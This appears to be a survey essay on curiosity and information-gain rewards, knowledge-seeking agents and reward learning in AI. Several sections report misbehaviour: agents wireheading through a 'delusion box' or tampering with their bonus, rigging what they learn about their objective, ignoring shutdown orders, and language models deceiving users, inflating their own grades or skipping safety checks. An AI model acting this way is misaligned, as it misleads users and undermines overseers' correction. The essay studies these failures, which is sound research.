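In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors, according to *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026). Burda and colleagues define the reward more generally as surprisal, −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model gave to what the agent then saw. Both versions are proxies for ignorance, since a model tends to make its largest errors where it has had least practice. But they also reward randomness. Even a perfect model can't predict a fair coin toss, so its average surprisal equals the entropy of the toss. Burda and colleagues add that even in a world without randomness, an agent will keep making errors if its model is too simple or if the agent can't see everything that matters.

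Designers can also reward the entropy of the agent's predicted observations, so that it chooses the action whose result it finds hardest to predict. If the agent's model is right, this entropy equals the expected surprisal, so rewarding it has the same fault as rewarding surprisal.

Information gain depends on the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. The agent gives a probability to each hypothesis about how the world works, and the bonus is the fall in the entropy of those probabilities:

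information gain = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after)

Before acting, the agent can work out the average gain to expect:

expected information gain = H(next observation) − average H(next observation, if the agent knew the true hypothesis)

For coin A this is 1 − 1 = 0. For the first toss of B it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Information gain is a proxy for useful knowledge, but it also rewards useless knowledge. It is also hard to calculate. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) notes that an agent has to keep track of many possible models, which takes a lot of computation when its observations are images. One substitute is to train several models and reward the agent for going where their predictions disagree. On pure noise, the models should all end up predicting the same average, so the disagreement disappears.

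The last candidate is learning progress, the fall in prediction error over time:

learning progress = error before an update − error after it

Rewarding an agent for reducing its error doesn't require a list of hypotheses. The reduction is a proxy for information gain, but it can also reward other things. If the agent measures its error on a picture it has just trained on, the error may fall because the model has partly memorised that picture, which is the mistake of scoring a model on its training data. An agent could also forget something and earn the bonus again by relearning it.

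The table compares these rewards for the two coins. Squared error is the squared difference between the probability the agent gives to heads and the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails). Learning progress is the expected fall in surprisal on later tosses.

| Average reward for the next toss | Coin A | Coin B, first toss | Coin B, second toss | Coin B, once the agent knows its bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
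| Squared prediction error | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Learning progress (bits) | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0 |

With either of the last two rewards, the agent never has a reason to toss A. The information gain of 0.53 bits is also the difference between the agent's present surprisal on B and the lowest average surprisal it could reach. So a designer can estimate information gain without listing hypotheses, by estimating how much of the present error will eventually go away.

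### The noisy TV

Like coin A, a noisy TV is an endless source of unpredictable observations that teach nothing. Burda and colleagues didn't see any agent get stuck on randomness in their games, so they built a test. They put a TV in the nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents eventually reached the last room consistently. These agents also had a reward for reaching the last room, which gave them a reason to leave the TV that an agent with only the bonus would lack.

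Hou and colleagues tested a version of learning progress on several tasks with added noise. Their agent uses one network to predict the next observation and a second to predict how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

expected error of the previous model − error of the current model

where each error is the logarithm of the mean squared error. The agent calculates the bonus on a new observation, before the model has trained on it, so memorising one random picture doesn't earn anything. They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions such as normally distributed noise, this kind of bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it. They describe the bonus as rising with information gain, but the inequality only sets a minimum, and a large bonus could still come with a small gain.

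In the first test, the agent saw pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to the same 0, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress bonus fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. A rival method that subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error took about 400 steps, and until then it gave larger rewards for the random digits. A method that rewards observations unlike earlier ones gave larger rewards for the random digits throughout the test.

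The next test was a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version a wall showed random pixels, and in another the agent saw a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. The learning-progress agent visited the most places in both, with averages of 1,434 and 1,340. Without noise it came second, with about 1,269 places against the top agent's 1,276.

Hou and colleagues also used a simulated car in a valley and measured how many of 100 combinations of position and speed each agent reached. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and gave the agent random readings. The table shows five of the seven methods.

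| Bonus | Reached without noise | Reached with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91% | 61% |
| Distance from earlier situations | 82% | 54% |
| Prediction error, for features that the agent can affect | 91% | 13% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33% | 13% |

The agent in this experiment could switch on the noise itself, so restricting prediction error to things the agent can affect would not solve the problem. Learning progress lost the least coverage when noise was present, but it explored less than several other methods when there was none. Its lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version is uncertain because each method had only five runs and the results for learning progress varied by about 15 percentage points.

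Hou and colleagues report that rewarding learning progress worked best in four of six Atari games. In Space Invaders, adding noise reduced its score by 3.9%, while the score of the method that had done best without noise fell to zero.

The clearest comparison comes from Bhaskara and Wang, who gave every agent the same model and changed only the reward. Their world is a 30 by 30 grid, and each square shows the agent a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Squares in the left half always show the same picture, which the agent can learn, while squares in the right half show a new random picture on every visit. The agents started in the random half, next to the boundary, and took 35,000 steps. Bhaskara and Wang then measured the average error of each agent's model on the learnable squares only. An agent that predicted grey for every pixel would have an error of 7.07.

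Their own method rewards the agent for the part of its error that it can still remove:

bonus = current error − estimated lowest possible error

A second network learns the estimate from the errors that remain after each update. This is easier than predicting the pictures, because the network only has to learn how hard each square is to predict. For the random squares, its estimate came within 5% of the true value after 400 steps.

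Two of the rivals in the table use random network distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the output of a second, fixed network. The first network's errors are large for unfamiliar inputs and shrink with repetition, so they indicate roughly how often the agent has encountered an input. Each result is an average of five runs.

| What earned the reward | Final error | Share of the last 5,000 steps spent in the learnable half |
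|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |
| Unfamiliar pictures (distillation) | 6.84 | 1% |
| Squares with few visits | 5.59 | 59% |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 | 32% |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 | 43% |
| Unfamiliar squares (distillation) | 2.22 | 53% |
| Removable error, with a separate estimate for each square | 1.91 | 32% |
| Removable error, with a network's estimate | 1.86 | 71% |
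| Removable error, with the true minimum supplied | 1.74 | 95% |

With four of the rewards, the agent learnt less than it did by moving at random. The agent rewarded for prediction error learnt almost nothing about the squares it could have learnt. The best methods also use prediction error, but they subtract an estimate of the part that learning can't remove. So prediction error was still an informative proxy, even though maximising it was worse than moving at random.

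The one-step version of learning progress did much worse than we might expect from Hou and colleagues' version. It measures the fall in error on the picture the model just trained on, so it can reward random pictures too. Bhaskara and Wang didn't test the version that uses new observations.

The result for visit counts is harder to explain. Bhaskara and Wang attribute it to the time this agent spent among the random squares. But late in training it spent less time there than the randomly moving agent, which had less than half the error. The order of visits may have mattered, because each model trained on one new observation at a time, so a long spell among random pictures could have overwritten what it had learnt.

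Random movement also had an advantage in this world because there were no walls. A wandering agent would often cross into the learnable half, whereas in a maze it might never get there.

If the estimate of the lowest possible error is too high for a learnable square, the agent has less reason to return, so the mistake may last. The agent keeps returning to a random square when the estimate is too low, and each visit provides data that corrects it. The lowest possible error also depends on the agent's model, so a square that a better model could learn may look like noise to a simple one.

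### Knowledge-seeking agents

Theorists have also asked how an ideal explorer would behave with unlimited computing power. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) defines an agent with no task and no teacher, whose only goal is to explore its world completely and optimally. The agent starts with a large collection of hypotheses about the world, gives each a probability, and updates them after every observation.

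Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out three versions of this agent. If ξ(x) is the probability that the agent gave to what it then observed, the rewards are:

- Square: −ξ(x)
- Shannon: −log ξ(x)
- Kullback–Leibler: H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after)

The Square and Shannon agents seek entropy, while the Kullback–Leibler agent seeks information. Seeking entropy is a good way to learn in a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result. Every hypothesis predicts exactly one observation, so the agent can be unsure what it will see only if its hypotheses make different predictions, and whatever it sees will rule some of them out. For example, if a coin always lands the same way, the first toss has one bit of entropy and the agent learns one bit from it, while the second has no entropy and the agent learns nothing.

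Orseau proved that his agent is asymptotically optimal in deterministic worlds, roughly meaning that it explores as well as possible in the long run. The proof covers only some ways of weighting the near future against the distant future. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he accepts that the 2011 agent behaves badly in random worlds and says one could call this self-delusion. The agent can mistake noise for information, as the entropy-seeker does with coin A.

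Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, switched the reward to information gain and extended the theory to random worlds. They proved that the new agent learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take, and that it doesn't treat noise as information. It also avoids traps it could never leave, presumably because it would have little to learn there. As Orseau points out in the MIRI interview, an agent whose goal was simply to predict its future correctly might jump into a trap where every observation is the same, because it could then predict everything.

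Aslanides and colleagues built approximate versions of these agents and put them in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. One tile was a dispenser that paid out at random, 75% of the time. In one set of runs, the agents knew the layout of the maze but not where the dispenser was. After finding it, the entropy-seekers stayed there because it was the only thing they still couldn't predict. The information-seeker had nothing more to learn and wandered at random, so it explored only slightly more than the others.

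In a second set, the agents didn't know the layout either, and the information-seeker explored far more than the entropy-seekers. In one run, the information-seeker found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had seen over 90% of the maze by step 440.

### A device for faking observations

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) considered what ideal agents would do with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. An agent that maximises a reward signal would use the box to show itself the highest reward, whatever was happening outside, because its goal depends only on its inputs (LessWrong, *delusion box*). Ring and Orseau concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, it would then behave like an agent whose only task is to survive. They also compared agents that seek a goal, correct predictions or knowledge,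 and found that only the knowledge-seeker behaved entirely as they expected.

The knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box. If it chooses an observation itself, it already knows what it will see, so it learns nothing about the world. It might try the box a few times to find out how the box works, but after that the box would only keep it from observing the world.

This argument doesn't apply to an agent that seeks entropy in a random world. If the box could show random pixels, that agent would have the same reason to use it as to watch a noisy TV. The argument also depends on the agent maximising information gain itself. In practice, the bonus is a number that a program calculates. An agent that maximises this number and can alter the program could report a large gain without learning anything.

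In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes a different defence, which is to define an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its raw observations, so that a faked observation wouldn't satisfy the goal. This works only if the model is accurate. Hibbard gives the example of somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Such an agent would therefore have to learn about the world before it could pursue its goal safely.

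### Information that nobody needs

Information gain solves the noisy TV problem in principle, but it rewards useless facts as much as useful ones. Suppose a bag contains a million coins like B, which nobody will ever bet on. There is also a coin C, which lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with equal probability. The agent must later choose heads or tails and bet on that side for 1,000 tosses of C.

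The agent gains only 0.03 bits from the first toss of C, because one result is weak evidence of a small bias. It gains 0.53 bits from the first toss of a coin from the bag, about 18 times as much. An agent that always chooses the toss with the highest expected information gain will keep tossing each coin from the bag until one side is three ahead. On average, it will make about 3.7 million tosses before it first tosses C.

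A single toss of C raises the chance of a correct guess in the bets from 50% to 52%, which means 20 more wins on average. Tossing every coin in the bag would add none. The agent would learn about those coins, so this failure differs from the noisy TV, where it learns nothing. If the environment keeps supplying new coins, the agent may never toss C.

The alternative is to reward the value of information, which counts only what improves later decisions. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define it for an agent that learns while it acts. Let V(s, h) be the total future reward that an ideal learner can expect in situation s after observing history h, and let h₀ be its history at the start. Then

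value of information = V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)

Searching an empty part of a maze has positive value if it leaves the agent with less to search. Watching a noisy TV has zero value because it makes the agent's history longer without helping it earn more reward. Lidayan and colleagues therefore treat watching the TV as reward hacking, in which the agent increases its total reward at the expense of the task. They also apply the term to the opposite mistake, in which an agent rewarded for correctly predicting its next observation may sit in front of a blank wall.

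Calculating V exactly means working out the best way to learn in every situation, which is rarely possible. Lidayan and colleagues instead let the designer choose a rough measure φ of how useful the agent's history and position are, and pay the agent for changes in it:

bonus = γ × φ(after) − φ(before)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When we add up the discounted bonuses over a long run, every value of φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first. The total is always −φ(start), so it can't change which way of learning is best. Lidayan and colleagues also prove the converse, that any bonus without this form will mislead an ideal learner in some environment.

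That result applies when a system is searching for the best way to learn. For an ordinary agent, which only looks for the best way to act, φ must also have an upper limit and never fall. φ can then rise by a noticeable amount only a limited number of times, after which the bonus is too small to make a bad policy look much better than a good one.

One test had 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When φ was the number of different levers tried so far, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus, then settled on the one that gave the reward. Another agent got a bonus for the entropy of its last ten choices. It also found the right lever, but kept leaving it to pull others because variety still earned the bonus.

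Their second test used a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Rewarding the car for its distance from the bottom helped it climb higher at first. But reaching the flag at the top ended the attempt and the rewards, so the car learnt to avoid the flag. When φ was a smoothed version of the greatest distance reached so far, the car learnt to reach the flag sooner than it did without a bonus.

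The same method can fix a bonus for prediction. Lidayan and colleagues suggest using the model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of observations. A TV can't raise that accuracy indefinitely, and the agent can't earn the bonus twice by forgetting and relearning. They suggest changing the set from time to time, but never during an attempt.

They also list information gain among the natural choices for φ, but the agent's certainty can fall. In the two-coin example, if B lands heads and then tails, the agent is again completely unsure about B. The designer would have to use the highest certainty reached so far, as with the car's distance.

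These guarantees cover where the agent ends up, but they don't limit the time it wastes on the way. The number of coins identified in the bag meets both conditions, because it never falls and can't exceed a million, but an agent with that bonus might still toss most of those coins before C. To avoid this, φ has to reflect which facts are useful, so the designer must know something about the later task and which environments are likely. Lidayan and colleagues describe a caterpillar that has to decide whether to leave a reliable plant to look at a nearby bush, which has better food 10% of the time. Whether it should look depends on that probability, how much it loses by making the trip and how much the future matters.

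The designer also has to value observations together, because two weak tests can be worth running even when either alone would be worthless, as in the drug example. An agent rewarded for each observation's separate value might never run the first test. The function V avoids this problem because it accounts for everything the agent might learn later, which is also why it is so hard to calculate.

If nobody knows what the later tasks will be, information gain may be the best available reward, but the designer can limit how long the agent pursues it. Aslanides and colleagues describe an agent that explores in bursts when the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, and otherwise pursues its ordinary reward. The threshold doesn't distinguish useful facts from useless ones. To check whether the agent has learned useful facts, a designer can write a few plausible later tasks, hide them from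 the agent while it explores, and then test whether it does better on them than an agent that explored at random.

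## Keep an agent from steering what it learns about its own objective

A designer who wants an agent to gather only useful facts has to know what objective the facts serve. Often nobody can write that objective down, so the agent has to work it out from people's answers, ratings or behaviour. If the agent acts while still learning, and its score depends on the objective it ends up with, it can raise the score by influencing what it learns.

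Suppose the true objective is either A or B, with equal probability. An agent pursuing A can earn 10 units, and an agent pursuing B can earn only 2. The agent asks one of two informants and adopts whichever objective it hears. The first informant answers A 90% of the time and the second answers B 90% of the time, whatever the truth is. The agent's expected scores are:

first informant: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

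second informant: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

The agent therefore asks the first informant without considering accuracy. It would even prefer the first informant to a third who always told the truth, because honest answers would give it an expected score of only 6.

If we count only what the agent earns towards the true objective, and pursuing the wrong one earns nothing, then asking the honest informant is worth 6 units. Asking the first informant is worth 4.6, which is half of what the agent's own score indicates and less than the 5 it would get by pursuing A without asking anybody. This is a form of causal Goodhart, because the agent intervenes on the evidence about the objective. An agent rewarded for information gain would have no reason to ask either of the two biased informants, since their answers reveal nothing about the true objective.

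Armstrong (2015) warned in *Motivated Value Selection* that the problem is worse for agents that learn their values while they act, because their current values guide the actions that produce the next evidence.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that would prevent this. It describes a learning process as a rule that assigns each possible objective R a probability, P(R | h), given the agent's complete history h of actions and observations.

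A process is unriggable if the agent can't change the average result. For every policy the agent might follow, this sum must be the same:

sum over h of P(h | policy) × (average objective learnt from h)

A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change which objective it learns on average. For example, an agent might be able to ask either of two informants about its objective. Asking the first gives a mixture of 90% A and 10% B on average, and asking the second gives the reverse, so the agent can shift the result by choosing whom to ask.

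A process is uninfluenceable if the objective depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's history only helps it work out which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = sum over environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

One example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. This rule can have different properties depending on what the parents would say.

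| What the parents would answer | The learning process |
|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor, as the child knows | Riggable |

In the second case, each parent has a 50% chance of saying "banker", so the child can't change the odds by choosing which parent to ask. But when the parents disagree, that choice determines the result, so the right career isn't settled beforehand.

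Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because gathering evidence about a fixed fact can't change our beliefs on average. But an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and sets its objective to a win for that side. Before the toss, the agent can press a button that swaps the objectives but not the sides. The objective is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will press the button, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

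Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If we allow a large enough set of possible environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average objectives, and so the same best behaviour. The counterpart's objectives can be strange. For the parents who answer independently, it rewards the child in one environment for one and a half times the banker objective minus half the doctor objective. With uninfluenceable learning, the agent finds a fact about the world, but the designer still has to choose the right fact.

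A designer with a simulator can check for both faults by running the agent under different fixed policies. If the average learnt objective changes, the process is riggable. If two policies make the agent certain of different objectives in the same simulated world, the process is influenceable, even if the averages match.

### Paying to hear the right answer

A riggable process can make an agent accept a loss that is certain under every objective. Suppose a child learns which career to pursue by asking one parent. The mother always says banker, which earns 10, and the father always says doctor, which earns 1. Asking the mother costs 1. The child asks her and gets 9, because asking the father would lead to only 1. Yet under the banker objective, asking the father and becoming a banker anyway would have been worth 10 instead of 9, and under the doctor objective, asking the father would have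 been worth 1 instead of 0.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss. For every riggable process, they prove that the original objectives can be replaced with others, in a way that preserves mixtures, so that the best policy does accept one. A riggable agent won't necessarily do so with its original objectives. For example, if bankers and doctors earned the same, the child would have no reason to accept a guaranteed loss.

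Their proposed repair uses a counterfactual. If we tell an agent to maximise whatever objective somebody will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the objective itself. We can instead tell it to maximise what that person would have written had we never turned it on, so that its own message is no longer evidence of the objective. In general, the designer picks a default policy and defines the true objective as the one the agent would have learnt by following it. The agent can then follow a different policy, as long as it can work out what the default would have revealed.

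They tested this in a small grid where an agent can fetch money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The default policy is to go straight to the mother, so her answer counts as the truth. An agent that asks neither parent keeps equal weight on the two objectives.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent's own score | Ordinary agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
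|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say but has to walk over and hear it before the answer counts. In the second, it avoids both parents because hearing "doctor" would make the money worthless. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer, although his answer reveals nothing about the mother's. Taking the money without asking anyone would have been better, with an average true reward of 4.9.

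The experiment treats the counterfactual agent's objective as correct by definition, so it measures what an agent loses by steering, not whether the mother gives good advice. If the designer in the two-informant example made asking the first informant the default, the agent would gain nothing by choosing between them, but it would still adopt A 90% of the time.

The repair also makes correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so the designer has to settle a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The designer may not be able to fit enough into that first description. Marklund and colleagues have a theorem under which a proxy may need to contain millions of bits. They suggest learning preferences online, which is the setting where rigging becomes possible.

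### A stated reward as evidence

Another approach uses evidence that exists before the agent acts. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward that a designer writes with particular situations in mind as an observation about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer tells a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass, but never thinks about lava. The robot may drive into lava if it follows this reward literally.

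They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour, by the designer's true standards, in the training environment. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate w for the true objective:

P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × value(w)) / Z(w)

Here value(w) is how good the robot's training behaviour would be if w were the true objective, and β is how skilled we think the designer is. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so a candidate w gets no advantage if all behaviour scores highly under it.

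For instance, suppose there are three equally likely candidates: avoid grass and ignore lava, avoid both, or seek grass and ignore lava. Avoiding grass during training is worth 2 units under the first two candidates and −2 under the third, and seeking grass reverses these values. Z is then the same for all three. With β = 1, a stated reward for avoiding grass makes each of the first two candidates e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the third. The robot becomes 99% sure that it should stay off grass, but it learns nothing about whether to avoid lava, because there was none in training.

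The robot also has to plan cautiously. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average value is zero, and a robot that maximises the average will drive across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample candidate reward functions and choose the path with the best worst-case reward. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it for the whole path, because no single candidate then had to penalise every danger.

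"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on simulated maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass in training, with lava covering 5% of the test maps. In one version, the robot could detect lava, but the stated reward gave it an arbitrary value. In another, two sensors agreed throughout training, but in testing, lava produced the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often in both versions than a robot that took the stated reward literally. It also preferred targets on which the sensors agreed, and it avoided lava even when it had no lava detector and had to rely on 50 raw measurements of each square. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted the squares into familiar types. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label some of the lava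 as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to infer the reward from behaviour planned using the classifier's labels instead of the raw measurements, which made both the reward and its uncertainty harder to estimate.

The agent can't rig this inference, because the stated reward and the training environment are already fixed. But it will avoid a pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a similar method, which trains an agent on the stated reward, asks people to compare the agent's behaviour with that of a trusted reference policy, and corrects the reward only where it was wrongly high. The method focuses its questions on faults that optimisation has exposed, instead of learning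 the whole reward from scratch.

### Using the fact that Goodhart's law applies

An agent can also use general knowledge about how proxies fail. Suppose it can do nothing, raise a proxy moderately, or raise it as far as possible. The gap between the goal and the proxy is equally likely to help or hurt.

| Action | Proxy | Goal if the gap helps | Goal if the gap hurts | Average goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
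| Leave things alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the proxy moderately | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Push it to the limit | 10 | 25 | −5 | 10 |

Without further information, the agent should raise the proxy as far as it can. If it then learns that doing so would be worse for the goal than doing nothing, only the fourth column fits. The best action is then to raise the proxy moderately, even though the agent still doesn't know what the proxy left out.

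Armstrong gives a more detailed example in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. People care about five known variables and 100 out of another 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. It has 1,000 units to spend, with diminishing returns on each variable. If its objective contains only the known variables, it spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest. If the objective is the average of everything people care about, it still favours the five but spends something on the others.

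Armstrong then adds the fragility of human values to the model by making the result only as good as the worst variable that people care about. The agent now spreads its budget over almost all the variables, with about one unit for each. If some variables need 40 times as much of the budget to raise, the agent neglects them when there are only a few. When there are 40 of them, the chance that people care about at least one is almost 99%, so the agent has to treat them all as important.

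The agent is cautious here because someone gave it the right list of variables and the right kind of uncertainty. When commenters mentioned adversaries and changing values, Armstrong replied that the model didn't cover either.

### When the prior over goals is wrong

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* objects that an average of several slightly wrong objectives is also slightly wrong. The average may withstand more optimisation than a single guess, but it could still fail badly if optimised hard enough. Including the true objective among the candidates doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose there are ten candidates, each with a probability of 10%. A plan that gains 2 units under nine of them and loses 10 under the true one gains 0.8 on average, so the agent will carry it out.

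Armstrong replied that the true objective would often fall steeply if the agent sacrificed something essential. If the plan lost 100 units under the true objective, the average would be −8.2 and the agent would reject it. This answers the example only if the agent's candidate objectives include that steep loss. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong accepts that the problem remains if the designer omits or miscategorizes a key variable, for instance by listing something essential as merely desirable.

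If the true objective isn't among those the agent considers possible, more evidence may not help. The agent may become confident in the wrong objective or keep switching between several. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that this can also remove a safeguard. An agent that is learning what people want has a reason to obey a shutdown order, because the order is evidence that it is doing something wrong. If its set of possible rewards contains a mistake, it may no longer treat the order as informative. Carey therefore argues for designs whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly.

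The number of possible goals may be less of an obstacle than it once seemed. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes assistants that must infer a person's goal from about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. But the goals come from a distribution fixed in advance, so this doesn't test what happens when that distribution leaves out the person's real goal.

### When the person can change

So far the objective has been a fact for the agent to discover, but people change their minds, and an agent can influence how. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want his AI system to show him conspiracy theories. He values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, as he gives them, will convert him if it has more than two steps.

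Using only Bob's initial preferences would prevent this. But if Bob began as a believer, the system would have to keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each either permitted some undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable action.

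Some influence is also useful. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that shopping agents should help people construct preferences, since a customer who doesn't know the products can't judge a recommendation. A good explanation then changes the preferences the agent is trying to learn. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change over time but fixes their sequence before the agent acts, so its guarantees don't cover an agent that influences those preferences.

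### Evidence from language models

Training can teach a language model to influence the people who rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on ratings from simulated users. The model learnt to respond to a failed booking by telling the user that it had succeeded or by talking them out of the trip. In simulated therapy, it learnt to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward this and to behave normally with the rest, even when the first group made up only 2% of users. A developer who checked only average behaviour could easily miss this. Filtering the training conversations helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Real users may react differently from simulated ones.

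One partial remedy is to separate the evidence from the reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) found that models inflated their own grades less when those grades no longer affected their reward, though some overconfidence remained.

There is less evidence that models avoid unwelcome information, as the ordinary agent did when both parents would say "doctor". In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) let four models check a safety report before launching a product. A successful launch earned 100 points and a failed one lost 150. In a set of 50 scenarios, all four models always checked when doing so lost them no points and had no further consequences. When checking lost them 60 points, their rates of checking fell to between 18% and 72%. But if every problem would cause a failure, a 60-point check is worthwhile only when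 the chance of a problem is above 40%, so skipping it was often reasonable.

OpenAI's o3 model checked for problems only 40% of the time when checking was free but created a duty to fix any problem found and might delay or cancel the launch. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the threat of cancellation, the rate rose to 86%. So o3 avoided checking mostly because of the threat to the launch, and less because of the duty itself.

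The choice of question can also steer the result, even when every answer is honest. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated a shopping assistant that asks a customer to compare two features and passes the answer to a separate recommender, which has no information about sponsorship. In one example, the sponsored headphones are more comfortable, the rival pair is better on another feature, and the batteries are equally good. If the assistant asks whether comfort matters more than battery life, a customer may truthfully say yes and get the sponsored pair, even if the rival's better feature matters to them three times as much as comfort.

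In 40 cases, neutral questions led to the sponsored product 40% of the time, and questions designed to favour it did so 70% of the time. The slanted questions left 12 of the simulated customers worse off and none better off. Merely telling the assistant that the platform would benefit changed nothing, so the steering was a deliberate attack, not something the model did unprompted.

A recommender that used Bayes' rule was affected about as much as a language model. It treated the customer's preferences as fixed facts, so its learning was uninfluenceable, and no question could change its beliefs on average. But a question can still leave out the fact that would have changed the decision. A sponsor has a reason to ask such a question, but an agent that wanted the best result for the customer would not. Li also tried accepting a recommendation only if it would not be a serious mistake under any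 preferences consistent with the customer's answer, and asking a neutral question otherwise. This removed almost all the harm, but asking the neutral question first worked just as well.

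## Check language-model agents that search, ask and run experiments

A shopping assistant with no sponsor may still ask customers useless questions if its training rewarded it for asking. Language-model agents work over many steps with tools such as search engines and code, and at each step they may look something up, ask the user or continue with the task. A reward for the final answer arrives late and doesn't show which earlier steps helped, so developers often add smaller rewards or penalties for gathering information along the way.

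| Reward or penalty | What the developer wants | What the agent may do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for each search | Look things up instead of guessing | Search for things it already knows |
| Bonus for each useful passage found | Find evidence | Collect passages that support an answer it already had |
| Bonus for information gain | Ask questions that matter | Ask vague questions with long replies |
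| Penalty for each search | Stop when it knows enough | Guess |

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and each search earns 0.1. An agent that searches ten times and then answers wrongly earns as much as one that answers correctly from memory. The developer could reward only the first three searches, but the agent would then have a reason to search three times for every question.

Rewarding an agent for finding evidence doesn't remove this problem. The HiPRAG training method rewards an agent for how informative each retrieved passage is and discourages unnecessary searches. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other methods on seven sets of factual questions. The larger of two HiPRAG agents searched on every question it could have answered from memory. It was also the most accurate agent of its size, answering 49.8% of questions correctly, so the extra searches mainly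 wasted time and money.

### Paying for informative replies

For an exploring agent, information gain is the change in its beliefs about the world. A language model has no explicit list of beliefs, so *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a reply changes what the model does next. It calculates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the agent's actual next action, first with the real reply and then with the reply replaced by "No information found."

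reward = average over tokens of [ln P(token | history, reply) − ln P(token | history, no information)]

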